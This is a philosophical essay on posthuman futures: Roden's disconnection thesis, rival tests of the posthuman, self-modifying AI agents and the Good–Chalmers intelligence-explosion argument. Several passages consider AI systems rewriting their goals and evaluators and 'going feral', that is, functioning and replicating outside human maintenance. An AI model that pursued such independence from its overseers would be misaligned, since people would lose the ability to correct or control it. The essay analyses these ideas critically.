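# Posthuman futures and whether self-modifying intelligence is continuous with human origins

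## What continuity with human origins could mean

A posthuman is a being that descends from humans or from their technology but is no longer human. None exists yet, and philosophers disagree about whether one could exist, what would set it apart from people, and how much of humanity would survive in it. The dispute has become more concrete because engineers now build AI programs that change parts of their own design, and nobody knows where a long series of such changes would lead.

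Much of the present debate starts from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper that the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge prepared for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge claimed that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without it, but 2030 is still ahead. He saw several routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, a very close coupling of people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. The new intelligences would then design still better ones, a runaway process that the statistician I. J. Good had named the "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

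Vinge could describe what would come next only by analogy with the rise of humankind. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can model the world in their heads and try things out there, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at far higher speeds would open a period as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight, and he expected the later machines to differ from us in some comparably deep way. In *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, the philosopher David Roden (2010) wrote that if the analogy holds, people could no more understand such a being than a rat could understand justice or public transportation. Finney, Hanson and colleagues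 (1998) had already debated with Vinge, on the Extropians email list, whether it does hold.

The analogy is an odd way to announce an end, however, because humans descend from other primates and still have a great deal in common with them. Vinge's own best case was that humans would become "their own successors", and he thought that knowledge, memory and thought need never be lost. His essay therefore proclaims the end of the human era but also describes its continuation. The two are compatible because a future can be continuous with human origins in one sense and not in another.

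### Four kinds of continuity

The narrowest sense is biological descent, the relation of children to parents. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has proposed a test that fits this sense, on which posthumans would arise if and only if enhancement created reproductive barriers between the enhanced and everyone else. Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, objects that Agar takes this test from an evolutionary past that may be a poor guide. Biotechnology can move genes between species, and the test doesn't apply to things that do not reproduce sexually. In the biological sense, a computer program has no continuity with human origins, but neither does a meteorite, which suggests that this sense misses what people are asking about.

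Roden therefore widens descent to include causal descent through technology. In his account, the ancestor is what he calls the Wide Human, the system of people, tools, institutions and domesticated things that depend on one another, rather than the species. Something is a wide descendant if it results from a technically mediated process caused by some part of this system or by an earlier wide descendant. The second condition allows descent to continue through any number of generations. If people write a program that writes another program, both are wide descendants, and so are all later programs produced in this way, even if no person has worked on the last thousand generations.

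One good reason to include technology in human lineage is that it has already shaped human evolution. Dairy farming favoured genes for digesting milk in adulthood, so early herders unknowingly altered their descendants' bodies. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon has made a similar argument about language, that early symbol use created a social world in which brains good at learning symbols had the advantage. If Deacon is right, human techniques helped to make the human species, and a line of descent that includes technology would not be new.

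Wide descent settles little, because it is very easy to have and impossible to lose. Birds, for example, descend from theropods, the group of two-legged dinosaurs that included *Tyrannosaurus*, through an unbroken series of parents and offspring in which every hatchling looked much like its parents. Biologists who classify animals by ancestry count birds as dinosaurs, and they are right to do so for their purposes, but knowing that a sparrow is a dinosaur is almost no help in understanding how it lives. Similarly, a machine that thought nothing like a person could fully count as our descendant, and its ancestry would not refute the claim that it had become something else.

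People who hope for continuity often mean the inheritance of content, such as knowledge, values and ways of thinking. This can happen without descent, as when an adopted child learns a language from people who are not its ancestors. Descendants can also fail to inherit content. Roden imagines descendants of ours who share their thoughts directly, in some rich, non-linguistic form, and lose the use of language as a result. They might then lose the capacity for what philosophers call propositional attitudes, the beliefs and desires whose content a sentence can express, and with it a central part of human thinking.

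Content can also be preserved to different degrees, and some parts can survive without others. A successor might keep all of our mathematics and none of our affections. Vinge raised the difficulty for a single immortal person. After some thousands of years, a mind of fixed capacity would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person, so it would have to grow. But once it had grown enough and looked back, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?" Vinge replied that the later being would be everything the earlier one was, and vastly more. This view of continuity as accumulation assumes that growth never removes anything that was there before.

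Finally, continuity could mean continued membership of a system that includes people. Roden calls this system the Wide Human, and a thing belongs to it as long as it depends on the system to keep functioning and contributes something to it. Members need not resemble people, so mobile phones and toothbrushes count. So do present AI systems, which need people to build and maintain them and human artefacts to power them. Under Roden's disconnection thesis, a thing becomes posthuman when it loses this membership through technical alteration. Membership doesn't depend on mental content either. A colony of uploaded human minds that needed nothing from Earth would have left the system, even with its memories intact. A wholly alien intelligence would still belong if it relied on technicians to repair its cooling and did some work for them in return.

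### Posthumans and posthumanisms

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) defines a posthuman by its capacities rather than by what it has left behind. A posthuman has at least one "posthuman capacity", meaning a general central capacity that greatly exceeds the most any current human could attain without new technology. He lists three general central capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive. Cognition includes memory, reasoning and attention, along with special faculties such as the appreciation of music or humour. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and respond appropriately to situations and other people.

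One of these is enough to make a being posthuman. Bostrom pictures someone on a 170th birthday, stronger than ever, who speaks a language that has grown out of English and plays elaborate new games with friends. This person has human parents, a human past and a place in society, and so is continuous with human origins in all four senses, yet counts as posthuman. Bostrom's definition also does not require descent from humans, so a sufficiently long-lived visitor from another planet would satisfy it. The definition is useful for measuring distance from the present human range, but not for determining whether continuity has been broken in any of the four senses.

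Roden has a different complaint, about value. Bostrom's capacities are all things that most people would like more of, and writers on the subject commonly speak of "enhancement", but Roden prefers "alteration". He grants that "enhancement" is only mildly evaluative, since a capacity can work better without making its owner better off. But the word still leaves out some conceivable histories. The descendants who gave up language for another medium of thought would have lost one central capacity and gained a new one, and it is unclear whether that is an improvement. The Borg of *Star Trek*, another such case, are a technically powerful collective whose members have had their capacity for reflection suppressed.

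"Alteration" seems the better word for asking what continues and what breaks, because it is neutral, and a break may be an improvement, a disaster or neither. One might object that it is too neutral, since beings whom technology had merely damaged would also count as posthuman. Roden answers that such beings would be unlikely to manage on their own outside the human system, though he does not rule it out.

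The same mixing of questions affects the word "posthumanism". *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism* (2026) points out that one can parse it as discourse about the posthuman or as discourse that comes after humanism, and these are different subjects. It helps to keep three positions apart:

- Transhumanism is an ethical view. Transhumanists hold, as Bostrom states it in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, that enhancement technologies should be widely available and that individuals should have broad discretion over their use.
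- Critical posthumanism is a view about humans as they already are. Its adherents reject the picture of the human being as a self-contained, autonomous subject, and Herbrechter (2025), in *Preface*, ties the movement to the idea that humanity no longer occupies a central position.
- Speculative posthumanism is Roden's own thesis that descendants of present humans could cease to be human through technical alteration. Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the Limit*, calls it metaphysical, because it asserts a possibility and does not recommend it.

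The critical position bears on continuity. If people have always been mixtures of body, tool and symbol, then a new and more intimate device only continues that pattern, and the philosopher Andy Clark has concluded that we should stop believing in a posthuman future altogether. Roden accepts the premise but denies that the conclusion follows, because a creature whose make-up was always open to change is, if anything, a better candidate for turning into something else.

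### What a self-modifying system changes

"Self-modification" can mean anything from keeping notes to replacing one's own goals. Understanding what is at stake at each level requires knowing roughly how current systems work. Most are built around a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data, mostly of human origin. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions, that set how strongly each signal counts in the next step.

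Training a language model typically begins with random weights. The model predicts the next word of a text, and a training algorithm compares the prediction with the actual word and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, the weights hold much of what the texts contained, though people can't read it directly from them. Reinforcement learning uses a score instead of a known answer, so people need a way to recognise a good solution but don't have to supply one. The model attempts a task, a person or program assigns the attempt a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

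To get an agent out of a model, engineers add a scaffold (many papers call it a harness): ordinary program code, prompts and tools that let the model act over many steps. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a general rule for how such an agent changes from one episode to the next:

*S*ₖ₊₁ ← *U*(*S*ₖ, *τ*ₖ, *F*ₖ)

Here *S* is the part of the agent that can be changed, *τ* is the record of what the agent did in episode *k*, *F* is the feedback it received, and *U* is the procedure that produces the next version from these. The rule gives a rough way to grade self-modification by what *S* includes and whether *U* and *F* stay fixed.

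The mildest changes affect only memory and prompts, the text that the model receives as instructions. An agent called Reflexion turns its error logs into written advice that it consults on later attempts. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reviews systems including Memento, which freezes the model and adapts only a bank of past cases, so erasing the bank restores the original agent.

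A deeper change rewrites the scaffold. STOP does this while the underlying model stays fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests modified versions of itself and keeps an archive of varied agents from which further changes can start. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) observes that what is retained is then a modified agent, rather than a solution or a memory, and that this agent takes part in the next round of improvement. The boundary with the previous grade is not sharp. An agent that writes itself a new tool has produced code, but *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) classes this with memory because a tool adds an available operation without changing how the work is organised.

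*SIA* (2026) describes a system that makes deeper changes, editing its scaffold and also updating its model's weights in response to reward. This matters considerably for continuity because most of what a foundation model learned from human writing is in its weights. A system keeps that inheritance however much it rewrites its scaffold, but retraining the weights could in principle erode it.

All of this can happen under a learning rule that never changes. Human researchers usually write the improvement algorithm, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, and it stays the same while the agent learns. In a system called Hyperagents, this rule, *U*, is editable. One agent does the tasks, a second agent improves the first, and the second can also be revised. The model's weights, however, stay fixed. A system can therefore skip grades, and one that can revise its own method of improvement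 may still think with an unaltered, human-derived model.

The evaluator, the test or score that determines whether a modification is kept, supplies *F*. Designers have experimented much less with this part. Systems that rewrite quite different parts of themselves mostly accept a change either because the model itself rates it as useful or because it raises a single aggregate score. But *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports on research agents that strengthen the rubrics and verifiers used to judge their output, and on Escher-Loop, a system whose benchmark evolves along with the agents. Even so, a stricter rubric may only serve the old goal better. If an agent changed its goals, it would change what the rubric is for, and the process could then stop serving human purposes even if it retained all human knowledge.

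How deeply a system modifies itself does not determine how far it has moved from its origins. A program could replace its weights, its learning rule and its goals and remain a wide descendant of humanity, still running on electricity that people supply. Conversely, one that could not modify itself might not need people if its makers had given it the means to power and repair its own hardware.

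## The case for a break when technology leaves the human system

David Roden bases his account of the posthuman on a system's need for people to keep it running, which can remain even after the system has deeply rewritten itself. He set out the account in *The Disconnection Thesis* and developed it in his book *Posthuman Life* (2014).

In a 2011 abstract, *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden first used the term "disconnection thesis" for the possibility that humans might be unable to understand posthuman lives or to value them by human standards. In the finished chapter, he left both possibilities open and made independence the defining feature. The later thesis could therefore be true even of posthumans we understood perfectly well.

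### The definition

Roden starts from the mutual dependence between people and the things they create. Cities, financial markets and aircraft-carrier groups need people to operate and maintain them, much as an animal needs its vital organs. People in turn need technical and cultural things. For example, no one is born able to calculate with arbitrarily large numbers. We do it with learned routines, such as long division, and with numerals that earlier generations devised. These dependencies hold the Wide Human together, so a member must both rely on the system and contribute to it.

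Roden's definition of wide descent is recursive. A basis clause covers whatever a part of the Wide Human produces by a technically mediated process, and a recursive clause covers whatever those descendants produce in the same way. The basis clause doesn't use the notion of wide descent, so the definition isn't circular. The phrase "technically mediated" is a small problem because a child conceived and born without any technology seems not to qualify. Roden's 2011 wording, "a replicative or productive process", included such children, and he could return to it without losing anything.

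In full, his thesis is that a wide human descendant is posthuman if and only if it has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration, or is a wide descendant of such a being. The condition about descendants covers later generations. A robot built by other robots on an asteroid could not have ceased to belong to the human system, because it would never have belonged to it, but it would descend from machines that had.

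Roden also describes leaving the system as going "feral", meaning gaining the capacity to function and replicate outside the human network. He thinks this has never happened. The move from hunting and gathering to settled life changed the whole system, but it did not enable any part to function outside it. Becoming posthuman would therefore interrupt a process that has been continuous through every earlier revolution. The definition does not specify a cause. Artificial intelligences, uploaded minds, synthetic organisms and altered people could all disconnect without having anything else in common.

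### Doing without a human essence

The most obvious way to define the posthuman is to name something that posthumans lack. An essential property of a kind is one that every member must have, so if humans are essentially rational, anything that isn't rational isn't human. Roden sees the appeal of this approach, which would make the boundary easy to draw and show what would be lost by crossing it. Suppose that humans are essentially moral persons, able to deliberate and govern themselves. A descendant that lost those abilities would then be posthuman. If persons are also the sources of moral value, as the political philosopher John Rawls held, we could know in advance that its condition was a loss. Roden compares this method to negative theology, which describes God only by saying what God is not.

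Roden objects that essences play no part in our best explanations of how living and social things came about. Natural selection produces new forms by amplifying some differences between individuals and damping others. It requires variation within a population, but no form that all the members share. Some philosophers of biology therefore treat a species as one large, scattered individual rather than as a type that its members exemplify. Roden borrows the philosopher Manuel DeLanda's term "flat ontology" for a world that contains only individuals of different sizes, with no essences to organise them and no priority of natural things over artificial ones. The Wide Human is one such individual, and something stops being human by separating from it, as a new species splits from an old one.

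This argument gives biologists a good reason to leave essences out of biology, since they can manage without them, but it doesn't refute someone who thinks of humanity as a moral category. Roden doesn't need to refute that view, because he claims only that his definition makes essences unnecessary. Raus, reviewing *Posthuman Life* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, finds this convincing. Critics who accuse Roden of essentialism assume that only differences of essence are significant, but posthumans are possible whether or not humans have an essence. In his later paper Roden adds the practical reason that if there is an essential human nature, nobody knows what it is.

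A trait can matter a great deal without being essential. Roden thinks that the ability to hold beliefs and desires expressible in sentences largely determines who can take part in human society. Descendants who had given up language might therefore leave the human system, and unaltered people might be equally shut out of the descendants' system.

### Reproductive isolation as a rival test

Nicholas Agar also distinguishes humans from posthumans without appealing to essences, but his criterion is interbreeding. He adapts the biologist Ernst Mayr's concept of a species, on which two sexually reproducing populations are different species if they are reproductively isolated from each other. In Mayr's account, isolation stops genes from flowing between the populations, so they diverge, and their growing differences strengthen the isolation.

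One virtue of this test is that biologists can measure fertility, but their measurements suggest that fertility is a poor guide to how different two creatures are. In 2022 a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used gene editing to join whole chromosomes in laboratory mice. Mice with chromosomes 4 and 5 joined survived and could pass on the fused chromosome, but they produced far fewer young when they mated with ordinary mice. The team had barely changed the genes themselves, yet rearranging the chromosomes created a partial barrier to reproduction. About one person in a thousand also carries a fusion of two chromosomes, usually without knowing it, and some of them have trouble conceiving.

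Deliberate changes to human heredity have so far suggested continuity. In the best-documented case, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced in 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos in which he had tried to disable a single gene, which encodes a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Such an edit would not prevent the twins from having children with anyone else. Most scientists condemned the experiment, and in 2025 three international bodies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. A long series of such edits could in principle make people very different from their ancestors but still able to have children with unedited people.

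Agar can answer part of this, because his test requires radical enhancement as well as a barrier, and fusing chromosomes doesn't enhance anyone. But the barrier still seems to be the wrong extra requirement. If two populations had the same greatly enlarged minds, but the technicians who altered one of them had also happened to fuse a pair of its chromosomes, only that population would be posthuman under Agar's test. The reason would have nothing to do with its minds.

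Roden's objection about gene transfer concerns why reproductive barriers matter. A barrier keeps two populations distinct only while genes travel mainly through sex. If laboratories routinely moved genes across the barrier, it would still exist but would no longer keep the populations apart. Agar could answer Roden's other complaint, about things that don't reproduce sexually, by saying that he was asking only about enhanced human beings. That would be fair, but his test would then not cover the machines that figure most in current discussion.

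### Why only agents can disconnect

Roden's first definition is too broad. It covers wrecked ships and discarded phones, which once belonged to the Wide Human and no longer do. In the 2018 paper, Roden therefore stipulates that only agents can disconnect, which excludes wrecks, ruins and old phones because they do nothing of their own after losing their human function. He also adds a condition missing from the chapter, that a technical change in a posthuman's powers could let it acquire purposes that humans had not set.

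The restriction depends heavily on what "agent" means. If agents must answer to reasons within a community, any posthuman is guaranteed to be a social being rather like us. Roden prefers a less demanding concept, on which an agent is a self-maintaining system with some degree of "functional autonomy", the capacity to exploit the world to survive while becoming useful to other things in turn. Arthritis lowers a person's functional autonomy, and learning a skill raises it.

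Nemura's (根村) *ポストヒューマン状況に立ち現れた＜倫理＞*, a Japanese study of Roden's ethics, explains the book's account of self-maintenance. The functions of an autonomous system are processes that depend on one another, and the system as a whole depends on what they jointly produce. This mutual dependence distinguishes the system from its surroundings. A plant needs sunlight for photosynthesis, but the nuclear reactions in the sun don't need the plant, so they are not part of it. An autonomous system doesn't need a picture of itself or an understanding of its own way of life, so an organism or machine that nobody would call a person could have this kind of agency.

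Living things maintain themselves by holding certain quantities steady, such as body temperature, but Roden asks why posthumans should have fixed tolerances of any sort. An agent that could alter its own structure without limit would keep nothing constant except the ability to alter itself, and people might be unable to recognise it as an agent. Roden concludes that his thesis has no criteria for determining when a disconnection from the human system has occurred. This is a large concession because, although the thesis still defines what a posthuman would be, someone watching might not know whether one had appeared.

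### Hard cases

Feral animals are agents by any reasonable standard, and they have left the Wide Human, to which domesticated animals belong. Dingoes descend from dogs that people brought to Australia thousands of years ago, and feral pigs descend from farm animals that escaped. They look like counterexamples, but Roden requires that agents leave as a result of technical alteration. This excludes the pigs, which became independent because they escaped or farmers released them, and which breeding had mostly made less fit for the wild. It wouldn't exclude a microbe that engineers had altered to eat a new food and that thrived outside the laboratory because of that change. The microbe would meet every condition in the chapter and would be an agent under the minimal concept of agency.

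Roden could accept that the microbe is posthuman, since he never claimed that posthumans must be impressive, but the book offers a better reply. In Nemura's account of it, disconnection is a relation between assemblages that have a very high degree of functional autonomy, which microbes presumably lack. This reply requires a threshold for functional autonomy, and Roden gives no rule for where to set it.

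A parasitic program that copies itself, steals computing time and contributes nothing raises a different difficulty. Members of the Wide Human must contribute something, so the program isn't a member, and if it lost its usefulness through technical alteration, it would seem to have become posthuman. Yet it would stop as soon as people switched off the machines. Roden's formulation in terms of going feral gives the sensible verdict that the program isn't posthuman, because it can't function independently. He should keep that formulation rather than the one based on membership, because something can be outside a system and still depend on it, as a plant depends on the sun.

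Roden allows that disconnection may happen gradually and may remain partial, as with descendants who think in a non-linguistic format but can still hold a halting conversation with people. Material dependence also comes in degrees. A colony of machines might generate its own power and make all its own parts except processors, of which it has a hundred years' supply. It could function without people for only a century. No agent is independent of everything, so we have to ask how long an agent can do without the human system and how much it would lose, and there is no single answer.

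A concept can be useful even if its borders are vague. Lions and tigers are different species, although species shade into one another while they are separating. Roden needs only some clear cases of disconnection, and a colony that had also manufactured its own processors for several generations would be clear enough. He does, however, have to give up the idea that disconnection is an event with a date.

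The apparent circularity is easier to remove. A thing is widely human if it depends on the Wide Human, and the Wide Human is the system of things that are widely human. Read alone, these statements would fit any closed network of mutual dependence, including a forest on another planet. But Roden does have an anchor. In a passage that Synthetic Zero's *Dark Posthumanism* (2016) reproduces, he describes the Wide Human as institutions, cultures and techniques that depend reciprocally on biological humans. One can then build the system up in steps:

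*W*₀ = all living members of *Homo sapiens*

*W*ₙ₊₁ = *W*ₙ together with everything that depends on *W*ₙ and contributes to it

The Wide Human consists of everything that enters at some step. A phone enters at the first step after *W*₀, and the factory robot that made it perhaps enters at the next. A forest on another planet never enters. The construction does not presuppose the notion it defines.

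The anchor has an awkward consequence, however. Suppose that people change themselves gradually and together, until after ten thousand years no member of *Homo sapiens* remains and their descendants are unlike us in every way. No part of the system ever left the rest. If the Wide Human is an individual that persists through change, as a species does, these descendants still belong to it and are not posthuman. If it must contain biological humans, it ended at some point along the way, and the descendants stopped belonging to it because it no longer existed.

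*The King of Weird Futures*, a review on Utopia or Dystopia, raises a related worry. New species evolved quickly on the Galápagos because the islands were isolated, but technology now develops rapidly and continuously everywhere at once. Anything disruptive is therefore more likely to come from inside the Wide Human, where the resources are, than from a separate enclave. Roden can reply that he is defining a break in membership, not ranking futures by strangeness. That saves the definition, but it means that the greatest change in the character of minds might involve no disconnection. Roden himself later worried that the Wide Human only reifies "us", treating human privilege as if it were an object in the world.

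His definitions of a posthuman differ on whether a descendant that leaves the human system can stop being posthuman by returning. Machines might live for centuries beyond the reach of people, then return, trade and come to rely on human suppliers. The chapter defines a posthuman as something that "has ceased to belong", which can be read as a fact about its past that no return could undo. On that reading, all the machines' descendants would be posthuman too, even those that grew up among people and could not live without them. The 2018 paper defines a posthuman as something that originated in the Wide Human but "now acts outside of it", so the machines would stop being posthuman when they settled among people.

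The later wording seems preferable because it keeps the term tied to independence. Roden could add that the history still matters. Whales returned to the sea without becoming fish, and returning machines would likewise keep the changes they had undergone while away. They might also change the people who received them. Nemura reports that for Roden a disconnection leaves open the nature of everyone involved, including humans, so the society itself might be different when the machines rejoined it.

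### Whether anyone could see it coming

Vinge thought that people couldn't predict what would follow the arrival of superhuman intelligence because the new minds would be too powerful. Roden reaches a similar conclusion without assuming anything about their power. He expects a disconnection to be diachronically emergent, a term he takes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A property is diachronically emergent if it results from a process that extends over time and nobody can infer it from the process's initial state, so people can discover it only by letting the process run.

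Roden argues that technologies with little in common might each produce a disconnection, so we can learn nothing from the concept alone about what posthumans would be like. To learn more, we would have to know which technologies can actually cause a disconnection. But the only sure proof that a technology is feasible is a working prototype, and once people have built one, the power to disconnect already exists. Roden compares this to the work of Boole and Frege on formal languages in the nineteenth century. Programming languages rest on that work, yet no forecaster of the time could have foreseen a computer industry from what looked like a rarefied branch of logic. In the book he also gives a reason why technology in general should be this hard to predict. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he regards technology as self-augmenting, since new techniques multiply the possibilities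 of techniques in neighbouring fields, and he holds that the causes of any large change are many, small and scattered.

Roden argues in a 2011 abstract that any simulation good enough to predict a disconnection would be so powerful that it might itself trigger one.

The conclusion is narrow because Humphreys's kind of emergence happens only once for each type of event, so people who had observed one disconnection could predict others of the same sort. The conclusion also doesn't imply that posthumans would be unintelligible. Roden argues that if humans have no cognitive essence, nothing is necessarily uninterpretable to them. He also argues that the technology that made posthumans might make go-betweens who could think in both human and posthuman formats.

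The argument is also much stronger for distant causes than for near ones. Nobody could have predicted the computer industry from Frege's work, but the engineers who assembled early computers had a fair idea of what they were for. Since Roden defines disconnection by independence, there should be ordinary, measurable signs that a machine is approaching it, such as how long it runs without maintenance, which of its parts it can replace, and whether it can obtain its own power. These measurements might give warning that a posthuman was possible, though they would not show what it would want or how it would live.

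### The duty to evaluate what does not yet exist

Roden calls the resulting ethical dilemma the posthuman impasse. People whose technology may produce posthumans have a duty to consider whether the result would be good or bad, because they would be responsible for it and the stakes are very high. But they may be unable to do so. Human moral thinking generally presupposes beings that can suffer, and liberal theories presuppose beings that can form and revise a conception of a good life. A posthuman might have experiences without experiencing itself as a subject whose life could go well or badly. Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* depicts such a future, in which trading programs replace conscious persons and grind up inhabited planets for material. Stross can make this future plainly dreadful because he invented it, but Roden thinks we might be unable to judge real posthumans fairly.

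He escapes the dilemma by arguing that posthumans are impossible to evaluate only for now, not in principle. Once a disconnection had occurred, people would be better placed to judge it, especially if they had altered themselves enough to understand posthumans. So if we ought to evaluate posthumans, we have an interest in making that possible by helping to create them or becoming posthuman ourselves. In 2011 he preferred becoming posthuman, because those who do may be able to shape posthuman life, while those who only witness it can't.

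The obvious objection to making posthumans in order to evaluate them is that it is reckless. Roden admits that some disconnections could lead to the rapid extinction of humanity, or something worse. A precautionary principle requires those who propose an activity that might cause widespread harm to show that it won't. If disconnections are diachronically emergent, nobody can show this beforehand, so making posthumans would be wrong under that principle, however much we wanted the knowledge.

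Roden's answer depends on how strict the precautionary principle is. A version that forbade every technology with uncertain long-term effects would rule out nearly all technical decisions, including the decision to give a technology up, because people now depend on technical systems and abandoning them could also be disastrous. A usable version must therefore require reasonable evidence of harm before it restricts anything. But evidence about a particular disconnection will not exist until some technology is about to produce one. Even a cautious society must then put itself in a position to recognise the danger, so Roden concludes that seeking to create posthumans is compatible with reasonable precaution.

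The last step doesn't follow. If the evidence appears when a technology is poised to produce a disconnection, that is a reason to go far enough to obtain the evidence and then stop to examine it, but no reason to go further. Other interests can also outweigh an interest in understanding something. Epidemiologists would learn a great deal from releasing a new virus, but no one thinks this gives them much of a reason to do it. In 2011 Roden had relied on a bolder premise, that precaution makes sense only where we know the worst case, and that we can't know it here. But extinction is bad enough to plan for, and we can do so without knowing anything about the inner lives of those who caused it.

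His argument about the limits of control is stronger. If nobody can tell which present technologies lead towards posthumans, a policy of stopping the dangerous ones will tend to come too late, and Raus considers stopping all technological progress both unrealistic and undesirable. The ethics that Roden arrived at in the book suits this situation better than the argument for making posthumans does. As Nemura presents it, this ethics describes the problem of how any functionally autonomous being can remain autonomous when caught up in technical change that it can't control. It recommends flexibility as a means to that, but leaves us free to decide whether to adopt it.

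The reviewer for Utopia or Dystopia argues that humanity has made moral progress, often through painful lessons, and that those who create posthumans should apply what it has learned, for instance by making sure that posthumans suffer less than we do. Roden can accept that these are good aims for people to have, but he sees a problem with judging the outcome later. By 2018 he had come to think that nobody can deliberate about becoming posthuman without prejudging the outcome, because the change would alter who takes part in the deliberation and the standards they use. A person who became posthuman to find out whether it was worth doing would have to rely on the judgment of their posthuman self, who might no longer care about the question.

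## From self-improvement to intelligence without limit

Roden's posthumans need not be more intelligent than people, only able to function without them. A different argument for a break with human origins concerns intelligence. If machines became good enough at designing machines, each generation might design a better one, and the gap in intelligence between people and their successors might keep widening. Such a future is unbounded in degree, meaning that intelligence keeps growing with no limit near the human level.

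### From Good to Chalmers

I. J. Good published the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. With its steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will be able to design better machines than people can.
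3. People designed it, so it will be able to design a machine better than itself.
4. The same reasoning applies to that machine, and to each one after it.
5. If every machine does what it can, there will be a series of ever more intelligent machines.

The argument ranks the machines by intelligence but doesn't establish how much more intelligent each one is than its designer. The gains could shrink with each machine, so that intelligence keeps rising but never passes some limit, just as the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on keeps increasing without reaching 1. Good needed a further assumption about the size of the gains to conclude that there would be an explosion.

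Good expected the first machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and thought that people would probably build it in their own image. He asked of the later machines, which other machines would design, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Vinge added the premises that the rounds would become shorter, because faster minds would do the designing, and that nobody could stop the process. He thought every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a law against it would only ensure that someone else got there first. Shorter rounds alone would produce only what he called "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, and not "strong superhumanity", which would also be better in quality.

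The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the argument its most careful form. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for superintelligence. A superintelligent system is at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument is then:

1. Barring defeaters, people will create AI within centuries.
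2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades, barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades, barring defeaters.
4. So, barring defeaters, AI++ will exist within a few centuries.

To support the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which lets him leave aside whether the machines would be conscious.

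The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible without something like genetic engineering. Brain emulation isn't extendible by itself either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or continue the training. Current foundation models come from machine learning, so the premise looks more plausible today than it did in 2010. It could still be false if human intelligence happens to be at a maximum, or if people can create minds only up to their own level. Chalmers allows for both possibilities but finds neither very plausible.

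A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a war or an energy shortage. Others are motivational, because people or machines may not want to continue, or someone may prevent them. Chalmers does not count everything that would prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because that would make his conclusion almost empty. But he admits that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as evidence that the capacity never existed. If a lack of computer chips is only a defeater, progress could stall for a century without counting against the argument. It seems fairer to treat a lasting shortage as evidence against the premises.

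### The proportionality thesis

The third premise carries most of the weight. Chalmers supports it with a "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This supplies the sizes that Good's argument lacks. Suppose that people can create a system 10% more intelligent than themselves. By the thesis, that system's best design will beat people's best design by at least 10%, so the next system will be at least 21% above the human level. If *G* measures the ability in question, AI₀ stands for the human designers, and *δ* is the ratio of the first machine's ability to theirs, then after *n* rounds

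*G*(AIₙ) ≥ *δ*ⁿ × *G*(AI₀)

At 10% a round, ability reaches a hundred times the human level in 49 rounds. If each round doubled it, seven would be enough.

These percentages depend on the scale. Suppose four successive machines score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on some test of ability. If we replace each score *x* with 1 − 1/*x*, the machines keep their order but score 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8, and no machine can ever reach 1. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which his argument succeeds, there will almost certainly be a rescaled one on which it fails. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that agree well enough with our intuitive sense of what makes one mind far more intelligent than another. That is reasonable, but it means nobody can establish an intelligence explosion from an upward-bending curve alone.

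Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. It needs only some ability that amplifies itself, as programming might, and abilities we care about that rise with it. Some of those may not rise. Machines could become vastly better than people at writing programs and no better at making peace. He answers that a strong designer might still be able to build systems with the other abilities. Skill in design has little to do with being happy, for example, but it may help in creating happy systems. Growth could therefore be uneven, and which human abilities kept pace would depend partly on what the designers chose to build.

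A journal symposium on the article drew 26 contributions. In his reply, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none focused on the proportionality thesis, which he had suggested was the most promising place to attack.

### Shrinking and growing gains

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this thesis. Put the human level at 100 points, and let the first round of self-improvement add 10. If every later gain is 80% of the one before, the gains are 10, 8, 6.4, 5.12 and so on. Their total after any number of rounds stays below

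10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50

which is five times the first gain. Ten rounds bring about 45 of these points, and all later rounds together bring the rest. Every machine in the series is better than its designer, exactly as Good said, but none reaches 150.

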